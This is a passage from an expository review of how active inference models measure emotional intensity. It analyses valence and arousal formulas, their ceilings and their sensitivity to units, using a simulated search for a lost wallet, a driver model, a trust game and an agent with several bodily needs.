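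Yanagisawa and Honda's equations imply a ceiling on pleasantness. With the constant ε in place, an observation can reduce the probability of any state by a factor of at most 1 + 1/ε. Pleasantness therefore can't exceed ln(1 + 1/ε), however large the prediction error, and surprisal levels off at the same value. Yanagisawa and Honda set ε to 0.001, which gives a ceiling of 6.9 nats; an ε of one millionth would give 13.8. Any positive ε produces a ceiling, but its height depends on how much spontaneous firing the modeller assumes, and they chose 0.001 without measuring it in a brain.

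## Intensity as distance from the centre of the circumplex

Most of the models so far describe a feeling with a single number or label. The circumplex plots a feeling as a point on two dimensions, valence and arousal, which suggests another measure of intensity, the point's distance from the centre. Despair can then be as intense as rage, because a point can be far from the centre in any direction.

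### Russell's circle

Russell worked out the circle from how people use words for feelings. In the first study in Russell (1980), *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, 36 students sorted 28 words, such as "delighted", "tense" and "gloomy", into eight categories and arranged the categories in a circle, with opposite feelings facing each other. Ten produced exactly the order he had predicted: pleasure, excitement, arousal, distress, misery, depression, sleepiness and contentment. With pleasure at 0° and arousal at 90°, "happy" came out at 8°, "excited" at 49°, "miserable" at 189° and "calm" at 316°.

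Two other methods gave nearly the same map. In one, 34 students grouped the words by similarity, and in the other, people rated each word for pleasure and arousal. Russell then asked 343 students how well such words described their own feelings that day. Their answers formed a similar circle, although its two dimensions accounted for only 46 per cent of the variation.

These studies mostly concern a feeling's direction from the centre. Russell thought a disk would be a better image than a circle, since moderately intense feelings would lie nearer the middle, but he didn't measure intensity. In the sorting study, a word's distance from the centre showed how much the students agreed about where it belonged. In *Circumplex*, a note to one of her books, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett describes the distance as representing intensity. Psychologists can test this assumption with people's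 ratings.

Barrett also points out that the two axes can be drawn at any angle in the circle. A point's distance from the centre depends on where the centre is, but not on the angle of the axes. Russell suggested that the centre stands for a neutral feeling, or for the level a person has adapted to. His vertical axis runs from sleepiness to high arousal, so the centre is a moderate level of arousal, not the lowest.

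### Looking for a lost object

Pattisapu and colleagues placed a simulated agent on this map. The agent has lost something, such as a wallet, and moves between connected locations to look for it. It can see the object only from the same location, and even there it has a 5 per cent chance of overlooking it. After each observation o, the agent's emotional state is

Valence = ln C(o) − expected ln C(o)

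Arousal = −Σ q(s) ln q(s)

Distance = √(valence² + arousal²)

Here C(o) is the preference probability of what the agent observed, and q(s) is its updated belief about where the object is. Pattisapu and colleagues compare this valence to the reward prediction errors that dopamine neurons signal. They equate arousal with the entropy of the agent's beliefs because earlier research links both arousal and uncertainty to activity in the amygdala, a brain region. They put "intensity" in quotation marks when they apply it to the distance.

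The direction of the point from the centre gives the emotion's name. The printed formula for the angle takes the inverse tangent of arousal divided by valence, which gives the same result for opposite points on the circle, such as anger and relaxation. A program has to use the signs of both arousal and valence to tell such emotions apart.

Pattisapu and colleagues ran five scenarios:

| Is the object there? | What the agent believes at the start | Its emotions |
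|---|---|---|
| Yes | It has no idea where the object is | Alert, then calm |
| Yes | It remembers the right place | Calm, then calmer |
| Yes | It remembers the wrong place | Calm, angry, less and less alert, relaxed, calm |
| No | The object may not be there at all | Alert, then calm |
| No | The object must be in one of the locations | Alert, then anger and depression by turns |

An agent that remembers a location for the object starts calm whether or not its memory is right. If the memory is wrong, the agent becomes angry at the first empty location, then moves almost to the opposite side of the circle when it eventually finds the object. When the object is absent, an agent that allows for that possibility gives up and becomes calm, while one that is sure the object is somewhere keeps alternating between anger and depression. Pattisapu and colleagues say that the agents in all five scenarios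 ended with low arousal and neutral valence, but by their own account the agent in the fifth is still agitated when the simulation stops.

The emotions are at least recognisable. The fifth agent's, for example, resembles what a person might feel after searching the same coat four times. Pattisapu and colleagues had no human data to compare the emotions with, so they rely on them seeming plausible.

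### How good it is to find a wallet

To see how strong these feelings can get, suppose there are eight locations, and the agent's log preference for seeing the object is 4 nats higher than for not seeing it. (Its preference probabilities are then about 0.98 and 0.02.) If the agent expects to see the object with probability P, the definition of valence simplifies to

Valence on seeing it = 4(1 − P)

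Valence on not seeing it = −4P

An agent with no idea where to look gives each of the eight locations a probability of 1/8. It also has a 5 per cent chance of overlooking the object when looking in the right place, so its P for the first location is 0.95/8, or 0.12. An agent that is 99 per cent sure of the location has a P of 0.99 × 0.95, or 0.94.

| What happens at the first location | Valence | Arousal afterwards | Distance |
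|---|---|---|---|
| No idea where it is, and finds it | +3.53 | 0 | 3.53 |
| No idea where it is, and doesn't find it | −0.48 | 1.97 | 2.03 |
| Expects it here, and finds it | +0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Expects it here, and doesn't find it | −3.76 | 0.78 | 3.84 |

A lucky find feels very good, an expected find hardly registers, and discovering that a wallet is missing from its usual pocket feels worst. This ranking of intensity is sensible, and it comes mostly from valence.

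After the disappointment in the last row, the agent still gives the expected location a probability of 0.83, because it may have overlooked the object. If it looks again and sees nothing, its valence is −3.16 and its arousal rises to 2.06, almost the maximum. It is therefore most agitated after the second look, when it no longer has a strong belief about where the object is.

Pattisapu and colleagues also found that the agent with the wrong memory was more relaxed on finding the object than the agent that started with no idea where it was. This result is hard to derive from the equations alone. If an agent can see the object only where it really is, seeing it removes all uncertainty about its location, so both agents should have zero arousal. The difference may come from how the researchers rescaled arousal before plotting it.

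### An object that must be somewhere

The same example shows why the mood of the fifth agent swings. Suppose the object is absent, but the agent is certain that the object is in one of the eight locations. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the agent visits each location once before starting again, although the simulated agents have to follow the connections between locations.

| Location searched | Valence | Arousal afterwards | Distance |
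|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | −0.48 | 1.97 | 2.03 |
| 3rd | −0.62 | 1.73 | 1.84 |
| 5th | −0.90 | 1.41 | 1.67 |
| 7th | −1.65 | 1.08 | 1.97 |
| 8th | −2.81 | 2.08 | 3.50 |
| 1st again | −0.48 | 1.97 | 2.03 |

Each empty location makes the remaining ones more likely to hold the object, so the agent becomes more hopeful and the next disappointment is worse. Meanwhile, its uncertainty falls because fewer places are left. At the eighth location, it expects to see the object with probability 0.70. When the object isn't there either, the agent has searched every location once and has no reason to favour any of them. Its beliefs return to where they started, arousal jumps to the maximum, and the cycle begins again. Searching can't end the cycle because the agent's model has no state in which the object is missing.

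If the agent also considers a ninth possibility, that the object isn't there at all, and starts with equal belief in all nine, its worst disappointment is −1.62 instead of −2.81. After searching every location twice, it is 98 per cent sure that the object is missing, and its arousal has fallen to 0.14. Finding another location empty would then produce a valence of only −0.01.

The distances in the table are less plausible than the emotions. From the first location to the fifth, valence steadily worsens, but the distance falls from 2.03 to 1.67 because arousal falls faster. If distance measures intensity, the agent's feeling weakens for more than half of the search, even as its frustration grows.

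The agent that gives up also ends close to zero on both axes, so its feeling has almost no intensity. This is reasonable for a lost wallet, but the equations would give the same result for someone whose child was missing and who was certain the child would never be found. She would expect the bad outcome and have no doubt about it, so her valence and arousal would both be zero. Joffily and Coricelli's measure had the same problem with a steady bad state.

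### The two ceilings

Valence in this model, whether positive or negative, can't be larger than the gap between the log preferences for the best and worst outcomes. The expected log preference is an average over outcomes, so it always lies between those two values, and so does the actual one.

Positive valence can therefore be as strong as negative valence, which was not true of affective charge. If the agent thought it was unlikely to find the object, each extra nat of preference for the object also makes finding it feel better, whereas positive charge eventually shrank as the preference grew.

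Because the agent sometimes overlooks the object, it expects to see it with a probability of only 0.95 even when it is certain of the location. Its worst disappointment is therefore −3.8 rather than −4, and every sighting brings at least +0.2. An agent that stood beside the object for twenty steps would, on average, get +0.2 nineteen times and −3.8 the one time it overlooked the object, which adds up to zero. Valence averages zero for any agent whose predictions are accurate, whether it lives well or badly. It stays positive on average only if the agent keeps expecting too little, and negative only if the agent keeps expecting too much, like the one that can't believe the object is gone.

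Arousal, like any entropy, can't exceed ln N for a belief about N states. More locations raise this ceiling, and sharper preferences raise the other one:

| Locations | Spread of preferences (nats) | Highest arousal | Valence on finding it at once, with no idea where it was | Valence on missing it where the agent was certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 2.08 | +3.53 | −3.80 |
| 100 | 4 | 4.61 | +3.96 | −3.80 |
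| 8 | 1 | 2.08 | +0.88 | −0.95 |
| 8 | 10 | 2.08 | +8.81 | −9.50 |

The last two spreads come from demonstrations in pymdp, a software library researchers use to build active inference agents. In both demonstrations, an agent searches seven locations for an object, and the value for not seeing it is 0. The value for seeing it is 1 in *Graph worlds* and 10 in *Sophisticated inference on Graph Worlds*, which shows how an agent can plan by searching a tree of possible futures. According to pymdp's *Control* documentation, these values are relative log probabilities, so the spreads are 1 and 10 nats. Neither demonstration calculates emotions. But if someone added this measure of valence, the second agent could have feelings ten times as good or as bad as the first agent's because a programmer chose a larger value for seeing the object.

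Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, write that the choice of that number has had "hardly any attention". They compare "soft" goals, which distribute the preference probability over several states, with "hard" goals, which put nearly all of it on one. With hard goals, the modeller can set the ceiling on valence as high as they like. On a grid of nine squares, putting a preference probability of 0.99 on the goal and dividing the rest equally among the other squares gives a spread of 6.7 nats. Raising the goal's probability to 0.999999 increases the spread to 15.9 nats.

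Even such a large difference in preferences may have little effect on how often an agent succeeds. Torresan and colleagues trained ten agents of each kind to cross a grid of nine squares. Without intermediate goals, the agents with soft goals reached the far corner 15 per cent of the time, and those with hard goals 14.2 per cent. It would be hard to tell from these rates alone which kind had the higher ceiling on valence. Intermediate goals helped both kinds, and the agents with hard goals then did better than those with soft goals.

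### Where to put zero arousal

Entropy is never negative, so if we plot it directly as arousal, every point lies on or above the horizontal axis. The lower half of the circle, which contains calm, relaxation and depression, stays empty. Pattisapu and colleagues report those emotions, so they must have moved the zero of the arousal axis. They say they normalised arousal before converting the points to angles and distances, but they don't give the rule. They suggest that the distance without this normalisation may correspond to intensity.

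The choice matters because distance depends on where the centre is. Suppose we put zero arousal halfway up the range for eight locations, at an entropy of 1.04 nats:

| State | Raw distance | Distance after moving the zero |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the object is gone, and has stopped hoping | 0 | 1.04 |
| Expects it here, and finds it | 0.24 | 1.07 |
| No idea where it is, and doesn't find it | 2.03 | 1.05 |
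| No idea where it is, and finds it | 3.53 | 3.68 |

With the new zero, finding a wallet where it should be is slightly more intense than failing to find it at the start of a search. Complete calm has an intensity of 1.04 because it is as far below the centre as complete uncertainty is above it. With a million locations, the halfway point would be 6.9 nats, and complete calm would be more intense than the worst disappointment of an agent that starts calm and whose preferences have a spread of 4 nats.

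The agent's calm consists of having no doubts about where an object is. Someone who knows that her umbrella is in the hall, and doesn't need it, meets the same description without feeling anything in particular. This weakens a possible defence of the result, which is that Russell's students placed "calm" near the edge of the circle and people describe deep peace as a powerful experience.

Moving the zero can also change which emotion the agent has. In the endless search through eight locations, every disappointment counts as a kind of anger if zero arousal is halfway up the range, because the agent's entropy never falls below 1.08. If zero is instead the average entropy over one full round, 1.62, the disappointments at the fourth to seventh locations fall in the quarter of the circle that contains depression. The swings between anger and depression therefore depend on how the modeller centres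 the plot as well as on the agent's beliefs and preferences.

Using the raw distance avoids the strange result for calm but creates a problem at high arousal, because it counts a nat of uncertainty as equal to a nat of disappointment, whatever the uncertainty is about. The order of a shuffled pack of cards has an entropy of 156 nats. If an agent's model included the pack, its raw distance would be very large even if it had no interest in cards, and finding or losing its wallet would barely change that distance. Pattisapu and colleagues cite research suggesting that emotional intensity is distinct from arousal, which is hard to reconcile with a distance that always grows with arousal.

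### Emotions at the wheel

Schumann and colleagues had to decide which uncertainties should count when they extended the model to drivers. They took their simulated driver from an earlier paper, *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025). This driver prefers to keep its speed, stay in its lane, drive smoothly, leave safe margins and avoid collisions. If it can't avoid a collision, it prefers a slower impact. In that paper, the team adjusted the parameters by hand until the driver braked and swerved much as people do in two kinds of emergency, then tested the same parameters in a third.

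The driver's preferences are better supported than the wallet agent's because they reproduce human behaviour, but that match doesn't determine their scale. The driver makes a new plan when its accumulated surprise reaches a threshold. Surprise grows as the driver's forecasts fall short of its preferences, and a constant controls how fast it builds up. If we multiplied all the preferences by ten and divided the constant by ten, the driver would react at the same moments. It would also choose almost the same manoeuvres, since gathering information plays little part in avoiding a collision, but its valence would be ten times as large.

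The wallet agent's valence compares one observation with one prediction. A driver can be frightened by a crash that hasn't happened yet, so Schumann and colleagues compare forecasts instead:

Valence = (average value in the current forecast − average value in the last five forecasts) / Δt

The value of a state is how well it satisfies the driver's preferences, and Δt is the length of one time step. The current forecast covers the present state and the next few steps under the driver's current plan. Because the driver's forecasts are partly random, comparing the current one with an average of five makes valence steadier.

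The division by Δt makes valence independent of the step length when changes are gradual. If the forecast gets worse by 2 units per second, valence is −6 per second whether the steps last 0.2 seconds or 0.1. (The last five forecasts are three steps old on average, so valence is three times the rate of change.) But suppose an oncoming car swerves, and the forecast drops by 2 units in a single step and stays there:

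| Length of a step | Valence over the next five steps | How long it lasts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | −10, −8, −6, −4, −2 | 1 second | −6 |
| 0.1 seconds | −20, −16, −12, −8, −4 | 0.5 seconds | −6 |

Halving the time step Δt doubles the most negative valence and halves how long the feeling lasts, so the total stays the same, as it did for an agent that corrects its errors faster. The simulated peak intensity of a sudden fright therefore depends on the step length. Valence also has no ceiling that holds for every step length, because the most it can reach is the full range of values divided by Δt.

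The division also makes valence hard to combine with arousal, because valence is now an amount per second while arousal is still in nats. A driver with a valence of −0.5 per second and an arousal of 0.5 nats is at an angle of 135° on the circumplex, where Russell put distress. If we measure time in minutes, valence becomes −30 per minute and arousal stays at 0.5. The angle is then 179°, which is misery, and the distance from the centre has grown from 0.7 to 30. Changing the unit of time preserves the ratio between two valences but not the ratio between two distances, so distance fails the units test more badly than valence does.

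### Uncertainty about what?

Schumann and colleagues rejected the obvious measure of arousal, the driver's uncertainty about where the other car is and where it will go, because it gave absurd results. The simulated driver judges distance from how large the other car looks, which works better at close range. A car about to hit the driver would therefore cause less uncertainty, and so less arousal, than a distant car that the driver will never meet.

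Even if entropy over positions had changed in the right direction, zero arousal would have had no fixed meaning, because the entropy of a continuous quantity such as position depends on the unit of measurement. If the driver's belief about the other car's distance is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, its entropy is −0.88 nats when we measure distance in metres and 3.72 nats when we measure it in centimetres.

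Schumann and colleagues instead base arousal on one question that matters to the driver: will there be a collision? If the driver's forecasts put the probability at p, the entropy of the answer is

−[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

The entropy of a two-way question peaks at ln 2, or 0.69 nats, when p is 0.5. The extra factor of one half in the paper's printed formula is probably a slip, since it fits neither this entropy nor the range the paper gives.

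| Probability of a collision | Entropy (nats) | Printed formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The factor makes no difference to when arousal rises or falls, but it would halve arousal's contribution to the distance from the centre.

Any question with two possible answers has this ceiling, but the modellers chose the question. The wallet agent's arousal can reach 2.08 nats because the wallet may be in eight places, while the driver's can't exceed 0.69 even in an emergency. If we compared the two in nats, losing a wallet could be three times as arousing as nearly dying. Dividing each by its maximum would hardly be better, because losing a wallet could then be as arousing as nearly dying.

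### Two encounters on the road

Schumann and colleagues simulated two situations. In the first, two cars approach each other at 40 miles per hour from 200 metres apart. Even when the oncoming car stays in its lane, the simulated driver's arousal rises a little, peaking at 1.4 seconds, because the driver can't rule out a swerve. As the danger passes, the driver's valence becomes positive, a mild form of relief. When the oncoming car does swerve, at 0.8 seconds, arousal rises and valence falls for several seconds. The driver brakes and steers away at 3.4 seconds. Arousal peaks at 3.8 seconds, because the driver isn't yet sure that the manoeuvre will work, and a second correction at 4.6 seconds brings it down. On the circumplex, the driver moves from anger to relaxation.

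In the second situation, the simulated driver has priority at a crossroads. If the other car gives way, the driver stays calm because everything happens as it expects. If the other car keeps coming, the driver starts to distrust it at about 3 seconds, becomes angry, and in the published example brakes at 5 seconds. Its state moves through sadness to relaxation as it realises it has avoided a crash.

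These responses are believable, and they show an advantage of forecasts over single observations, because the driver's feelings begin before anything has gone wrong. Schumann and colleagues cite other research that also found drivers get angry when others break the rules, but they haven't compared their curves with measurements from people.

They also admit that valence covers only short-term surprises. In the model, a driver stuck in a traffic jam soon predicts it accurately, so valence returns to zero, although a real driver who had expected a clear road might fume for an hour. They suggest adding slower levels that track long-term expectations. This would make the annoyance last longer, but it would still fade once the slower levels had adjusted.

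### When the crash is certain

In some runs at the crossroads, the driver brakes too late. In the published example, it brakes at 5.2 seconds, when its arousal has already been falling. Arousal falls because the driver has become certain that it will crash, and a crash probability of 1 has the same entropy as a probability of 0. Valence starts to rise because braking has turned the expected high-speed impact into a slower one, which the driver prefers. The driver's state moves from anger through sadness to depression.

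This case is the clearest evidence that arousal, defined in this way, doesn't measure intensity. On the raw scale, both arousal and the size of valence shrink once the driver has accepted the forecast, so the point moves towards the centre. The driver's emotion just before an unavoidable impact would therefore count as less intense than when there was still an even chance of escape. Some people do report feeling strangely calm in accidents, but a measure of intensity shouldn't make calm mathematically necessary.

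Schumann and colleagues say arousal falls because the model leaves out uncertainty about how bad a crash will be. A real driver who is sure to crash still doesn't know whether she will be hurt or killed, and this could keep her arousal high. To include this uncertainty, they would need to model the mechanics and severity of a collision.

The explanation works only while the consequences are in doubt. Suppose the driver thinks she has a 30 per cent chance of being unhurt, a 50 per cent chance of injury and a 20 per cent chance of death. The entropy of these outcomes is 1.03 nats, which is higher than it could be with only two possible outcomes. If the chance of death rises to 98 per cent, with 1 per cent for each of the others, the entropy falls to 0.11 nats, so the driver would be less aroused when she was almost sure to die than when she might survive. Adding more outcomes, such as how long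 she will be in pain, would only postpone the problem until she was certain about those as well.

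## Affective charge between social partners

In the trust game that Shah and Pashea simulated, certainty about a bad outcome can produce positive affective charge, whereas in the driving model, certainty about a crash lowers arousal. The agent in the trust game updates its confidence estimate for each partner using a charge that depends on how well it predicted that partner's response, whereas the rat's charge came from changes in its beliefs about its own plans.

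### Four partners

The agent starts each round with 10 units and invests between 0 and 5 of them in one partner. If the partner cooperates, the investment triples and the two split it equally. If the partner defects, the agent loses the investment. Investing the full 5 leaves the agent with either 12.5 or 5, while investing nothing guarantees 10.

The agent can't see a partner's type or its current stance, and has to infer both from its responses and the payoffs. Together they determine the probability that the partner cooperates:

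| Stance | Cooperator | Reciprocator | Exploiter | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Neutral | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Hostile | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Large investments tend to make partners more trusting, and small ones tend to make them hostile. Hostility takes longer to repair than to cause. The partners are simple scripts that follow these probabilities and have no beliefs or confidence of their own.

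### One round of updating

When a partner responds, the agent takes the probability p that it had given to that response and calculates

Charge = α ln(p / 0.5)

The gain α sets how strongly the result counts as evidence about the agent's confidence. A guess between the two possible responses would give each a probability of 0.5. Charge is positive if the agent's prediction was better than a guess and negative if it was worse.

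The agent then revises its belief about β, the inverse of its confidence, which can be 0.5, 0.67, 1, 1.5 or 2. First, it moves a fifth of the probability at each middle value to the neighbouring values, to allow for the possibility that confidence has drifted since the last round. It then multiplies the probability of each value by exp(charge/β) and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Positive charge favours low values of β, and so high confidence. The policy precision γ for that partner is a fixed baseline divided by the average β.

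Suppose α is 3, the agent starts with all its belief on β = 1, and it is sure that its partner is a hostile exploiter. It invests 2 units anyway. If the drift is equal in both directions, the update gives:

| | Partner defects, as expected | Partner unexpectedly cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Probability the agent gave this | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Agent's payoff | 8 | 11 |
| Charge | +1.76 | −4.83 |
| Average β afterwards | 0.95 | 1.19 |
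| γ compared with the baseline | 5% higher | 16% lower |

The agent's confidence can rise when it loses money and fall when it makes money. This is reasonable because confidence here measures how well the agent understands its partner. If a partner it took for an exploiter suddenly cooperates, the agent may have misjudged that partner.

### What confidence changed

Shah and Pashea ran the game 30 times for 200 rounds each. Precision correlated at −0.66 with how surprising the partners' responses were. Its correlation with payoff was 0.09, not clearly different from zero. The correlation with surprise is partly built in, because surprise drives the update to precision, but the simulation shows that it holds when the agent also chooses its partners. It weakened to −0.45 when the agent pooled the evidence from all four partners into one estimate of confidence.

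Confidence made the agent commit more firmly to its plans. The entropy of its choice among 5,184 combinations of partner and plan fell from 7.66 to 6.89 nats, equivalent to going from about 2,100 equally likely options to about 980. The drop disappeared in a version that updated β as usual but kept γ fixed. The average β varied about as much in that version, so an agent can have a working confidence estimate that doesn't affect what it does.

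Firmer commitment didn't clearly increase the agent's earnings. The agent earned 2,003 units on average, compared with 1,967 when γ was fixed, and the difference could have been due to chance. An agent that never invested would have earned exactly 2,000.

The confidence mechanism also did not make the agent choose cooperative partners more often. The agent chose the cooperator in 29.6 per cent of rounds with the mechanism and 30.7 per cent without it. A large effect was unlikely under the choice rule, because γ exaggerates the differences between plans for the same partner but leaves that partner's average score unchanged.

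In a separate test of betrayal, an exploiter that had been trusting turned hostile at round 31 of 120. Across the whole episode, the agent's policy entropy was 2.15 nats lower than without the mechanism, and it earned 58 units more. Shah and Pashea warn that confidence built up before a betrayal can keep influencing choices afterward. The agent can't anticipate this because its model of the world doesn't include β.

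The gain largely determines how quickly the agent can lose that confidence. Suppose the agent fully trusts a cooperator, which then defects. The agent had given defection a probability of 0.05, so the charge is −2.3α. If the agent considered the highest and lowest levels of confidence equally likely before the defection, the odds of the highest against the lowest would fall to about 0.7 to 1 with a gain of 0.1, and to about 1 to 32,000 with a gain of 3.

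Confidence also made little difference to how often the agent chose a partner that had betrayed it and then reformed. The default agent chose this partner in 58.4 per cent of rounds after the partner reformed, compared with 58.6 per cent for an agent without the confidence mechanism.

### The limits on charge and confidence

Charge can't exceed α ln 2, or about 0.69α, because p can't exceed 1. It has no lower limit, because p can be arbitrarily close to zero. The upper limit depends on the baseline, which here is a guess between two responses. With six possible responses and a baseline of 1/6, the upper limit would be α ln 6, or about 1.79α.

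The cooperation probabilities narrow this range. The agent uses the same table to make its predictions, so the most probable response it can expect is cooperation from a trusting cooperator, at 0.95, and the least probable is defection by the same partner, at 0.05. Charge therefore lies between −2.30α and +0.64α. Both limits depend on the probabilities the modeller chooses, but the lower one is much more sensitive to them. Changing 0.95 to 0.99 would move the lower limit to −3.91α but raise the upper limit only to +0.68α.

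The grid of values for β separately limits confidence, and Shah and Pashea say they chose it partly to bound the dynamics. The average β must stay between 0.5 and 2, so γ stays between half and twice its baseline. The grid also limits precision after every observation, whereas the rat's two values of β limited it only at the start of a trial. On the grid, β can never become negative.

The grid also hides most of the growth in charge when the gain increases. The table combines the range of charge with the average swing in β that Shah and Pashea measured in their betrayal simulations:

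| Gain α | Possible range of charge | Average swing in β |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.12 to +0.03 | 0.10 |
| 1 | −2.30 to +0.64 | 0.28 |
| 8 | −18.42 to +5.13 | 0.68 |

Raising the gain 160-fold widens the range of charge by the same factor, but the swing in β grew only about sevenfold. The swing could not have exceeded 1.5 at any gain. Some of the swing at low gain may not come from charge. An agent that starts at β = 1 and receives no charge would still drift towards about 1.1, because the random steps spread its belief over a grid whose upper values are further apart.

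An observer who saw only the agent's behaviour could therefore badly underestimate how much its charge had grown. But the growth may not mean much, because multiplying α, every value of β and the baseline for γ by 10 makes all charges ten times as large without changing the agent's behaviour. Dividing charge by α leaves ln(p/0.5), which is in nats and doesn't depend on the scale of the agent's preferences. It doesn't depend on the stakes either, so the same prediction produces the same charge whether the agent has invested everything or nothing.

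### The partner who reliably defects

Shah and Pashea say that affective precision is not a model of felt valence, so what follows is not an objection to their work. The distinction matters because they call their signal "affective charge", and the rat model uses the same name for evidence about valence.

If the agent's predictions are accurate, its average charge is α(ln 2 − H), where H is the entropy of the partner's response. H is at most ln 2, so the average is never negative. In the next table, each partner's stance is fixed, and the agent knows it and invests all 5 units.

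| Partner | Chance of cooperating | Average payoff | Average charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting cooperator | 0.95 | 12.1 | +0.49α |
| Neutral reciprocator | 0.70 | 10.3 | +0.08α |
| Neutral random partner | 0.50 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Neutral exploiter | 0.35 | 7.6 | +0.05α |
| Hostile exploiter | 0.10 | 5.8 | +0.37α |

The agent's affective charge is higher with the hostile exploiter than with any other partner except the trusting cooperator. It is also higher when the agent is cheated nine times out of ten than when it is cheated half the time. These results suggest that charge doesn't measure how good an interaction feels.

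In the betrayal test, the exploiter cooperates 70 per cent of the time before the betrayal, and an agent that knows this gets a charge of +0.34α from each act of cooperation. The first defection after the switch gives −0.51α. Once the agent understands that the partner is now hostile, however, every defection gives +0.59α, so the agent would feel better about being cheated than it had felt about being treated well.

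This charge doesn't fade as the agent becomes sure, unlike the rat's, which becomes very small when a confident plan keeps succeeding. It could therefore represent a lasting feeling, which several earlier measures could not, but in a lasting bad relationship it is positive when it should be negative. Using each partner's usual level of surprise as the baseline, instead of 0.5, would bring the average charge to zero, which would represent indifference to steady mistreatment instead of pleasure.

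People's feelings in a similar situation follow a different pattern. In *Neural and computational processes underlying dynamic changes in self-esteem*, Will, Rutledge and colleagues (2017) told 40 volunteers that strangers had judged their online profiles. The strangers belonged to four groups, which approved of people 85, 70, 30 or 15 per cent of the time. The volunteers predicted each verdict, saw it, and regularly rated how good they felt about themselves. Their self-esteem rose most after approval from the harshest group and fell most after disapproval from the kindest.

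For someone who knew those approval rates, the trust game's formula would make both of these charges −1.20α, because the two verdicts are equally surprising. It would also give +0.53α for an expected rejection by the harshest group. Will and colleagues found that rejection hurt less when people expected it, not that it became pleasant.

In *Self-esteem depends on beliefs about the rate of change of social approval*, Low, Hopper and colleagues (2022) tested whether being right adds a little pleasure by including a reward for correct predictions in a model of self-esteem ratings. This made the model worse, after accounting for its extra complexity, in two samples of about 60 people each. They call the analysis exploratory because the task wasn't designed to study the pleasure of predicting correctly, but it gives no support to the idea that a well-predicted rejection feels good.

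### Valence with free weights

*Geometric Hyperscanning of Affect under Active Inference* proposes a social measure that is meant to be valence. Hyperscanning means recording the brain activity of two or more people at the same time as they interact. The proposal takes its formula from Jiang and Luo (2025), in *Valence Computation as Higher-order Inference via Conceptual Self-Processing*:

Valence = w₁ × self-model error × self-relevance + w₂ × remembered valence

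The self-model error is the gap between how a person expected to see herself in a situation and how she does see herself. Self-relevance is how much the situation matters to who she is. The last term carries over feelings from similar occasions. (The original symbols for the weights are α and β, but they are unrelated to the gain and the rate parameter in the trust game.)

This formula includes some of the stakes that the trust game's charge leaves out. A man might have equally large errors when he learns that his daughter is afraid of him and when he learns that he is worse at chess than he thought, but the first would normally be far more relevant to the self.

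The weights put almost no limit on the size of valence. Nothing limits w₁, so doubling it doubles the immediate feeling. The other weight, w₂, must lie between 0 and 1, but feelings can still build up a great deal within that range. Suppose the first term is 1 on every occasion and the remembered valence is simply the previous one. Valence then levels off at 1/(1 − w₂), which is 2 if w₂ is 0.5 and 100 if w₂ is 0.99. In the proposal, though, remembered valence is a decaying sum of many past valences. If each counts half as much as the one after it, any w₂ above 0.5 makes valence grow for as long as the situation continues.

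The formula can also give a feeling the wrong sign. Jiang and Luo define the error as a distance, which can't be negative, and expect a large one to produce guilt or shame. But with positive weights and positive self-relevance, a larger error makes valence more positive. A modeller could fix this by making w₁ negative, but then the immediate term could never be positive, and any pride would have to come from memory.

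A second equation in the hyperscanning proposal defines "realized valence" as the expected log probability of outcomes, given the valence the agent expected. If the outcomes are discrete, as in the trust game, this number can't be above zero. Realized valence would therefore never rise above neutral, although the proposal also describes states of high positive valence.

When a partner reliably defects, the first equation at least doesn't make mistreatment pleasant. Someone who already sees herself as a person others cheat has no self-model error when she is cheated again, so only the remembered valence is left. If that is the previous valence and w₂ is 0.9, a valence of −10 shrinks to about −3.5 after ten more betrayals. Her distress fades without any real recovery, because she has accepted a low opinion of herself.

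Nobody has tested these consequences in a simulation of the proposal. Jiang and Luo give no values for the weights, and the hyperscanning paper leaves simulated agents to future work. It suggests detecting emotional ruptures and repairs by measuring changes in the pattern of connections between two people's brain signals. Hinrichs, Guzmán and Weber (2025), in *On a Geometry of Interbrain Networks*, tried a version of that measure on artificial networks of 1,000 points. When they randomly rewired an orderly network, the measure rose sharply once about 1 per cent of the links had changed. The networks contained no agents and no valence, so a sharp rise shows that the connections have reorganised, but not whether anyone feels better or worse, or how strongly.

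## An artificial agent with several needs

Most of the researchers so far built agents to model feelings, without suggesting that the agents had any. Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, argue that an agent of the right kind may really have feelings. At the University of Cape Town, the neuropsychologist Mark Solms and his team are developing an agent that has to satisfy several needs to stay "alive". Their argument depends on those needs differing in kind, which raises the question of whether an agent's hunger can be as intense as its thirst.

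### Food, water and sleep

*Sophisticated Learning* (Hodson, Grimbly and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of the agent. It moves around a grid of 100 squares looking for food, water and sleep. Their locations depend on the season, which has a 5 per cent chance of changing at each step. The agent can see which season it is only from a hill in the middle of the grid, and it has to learn where each resource is in each season.

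Three timers count the steps since the agent last had food, water and sleep, and the agent always knows their exact values. The timers also set its preferences. Water is worth 3 after three steps without it and 15 after fifteen, while an empty square is worth −1. These numbers act as log preferences, like the wallet agent's, but they change with the state of the body. The agent therefore has to account for how its actions will change its preferences when it plans.

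If the agent goes 22 steps without food, 20 without water or 25 without sleep, it receives a penalty of −500 and the trial ends. Otherwise the trial lasts 100 steps. Hodson and colleagues were comparing planning methods and did not study emotion. Their best planner survived for about 27 steps by the 20th trial and 41 by the 40th.

### How one need gets priority

Solms and colleagues think feelings evolved for situations in which reflexes fail. Normal breathing doesn't help an animal in a burning building, but an animal that can feel its suffocation getting better or worse can tell whether its actions are helping. It can't attend to all its needs at once, so it feels only the one that has priority. Priority depends on opportunity as well as urgency, so a lecturer may not notice a full bladder until the lecture ends.

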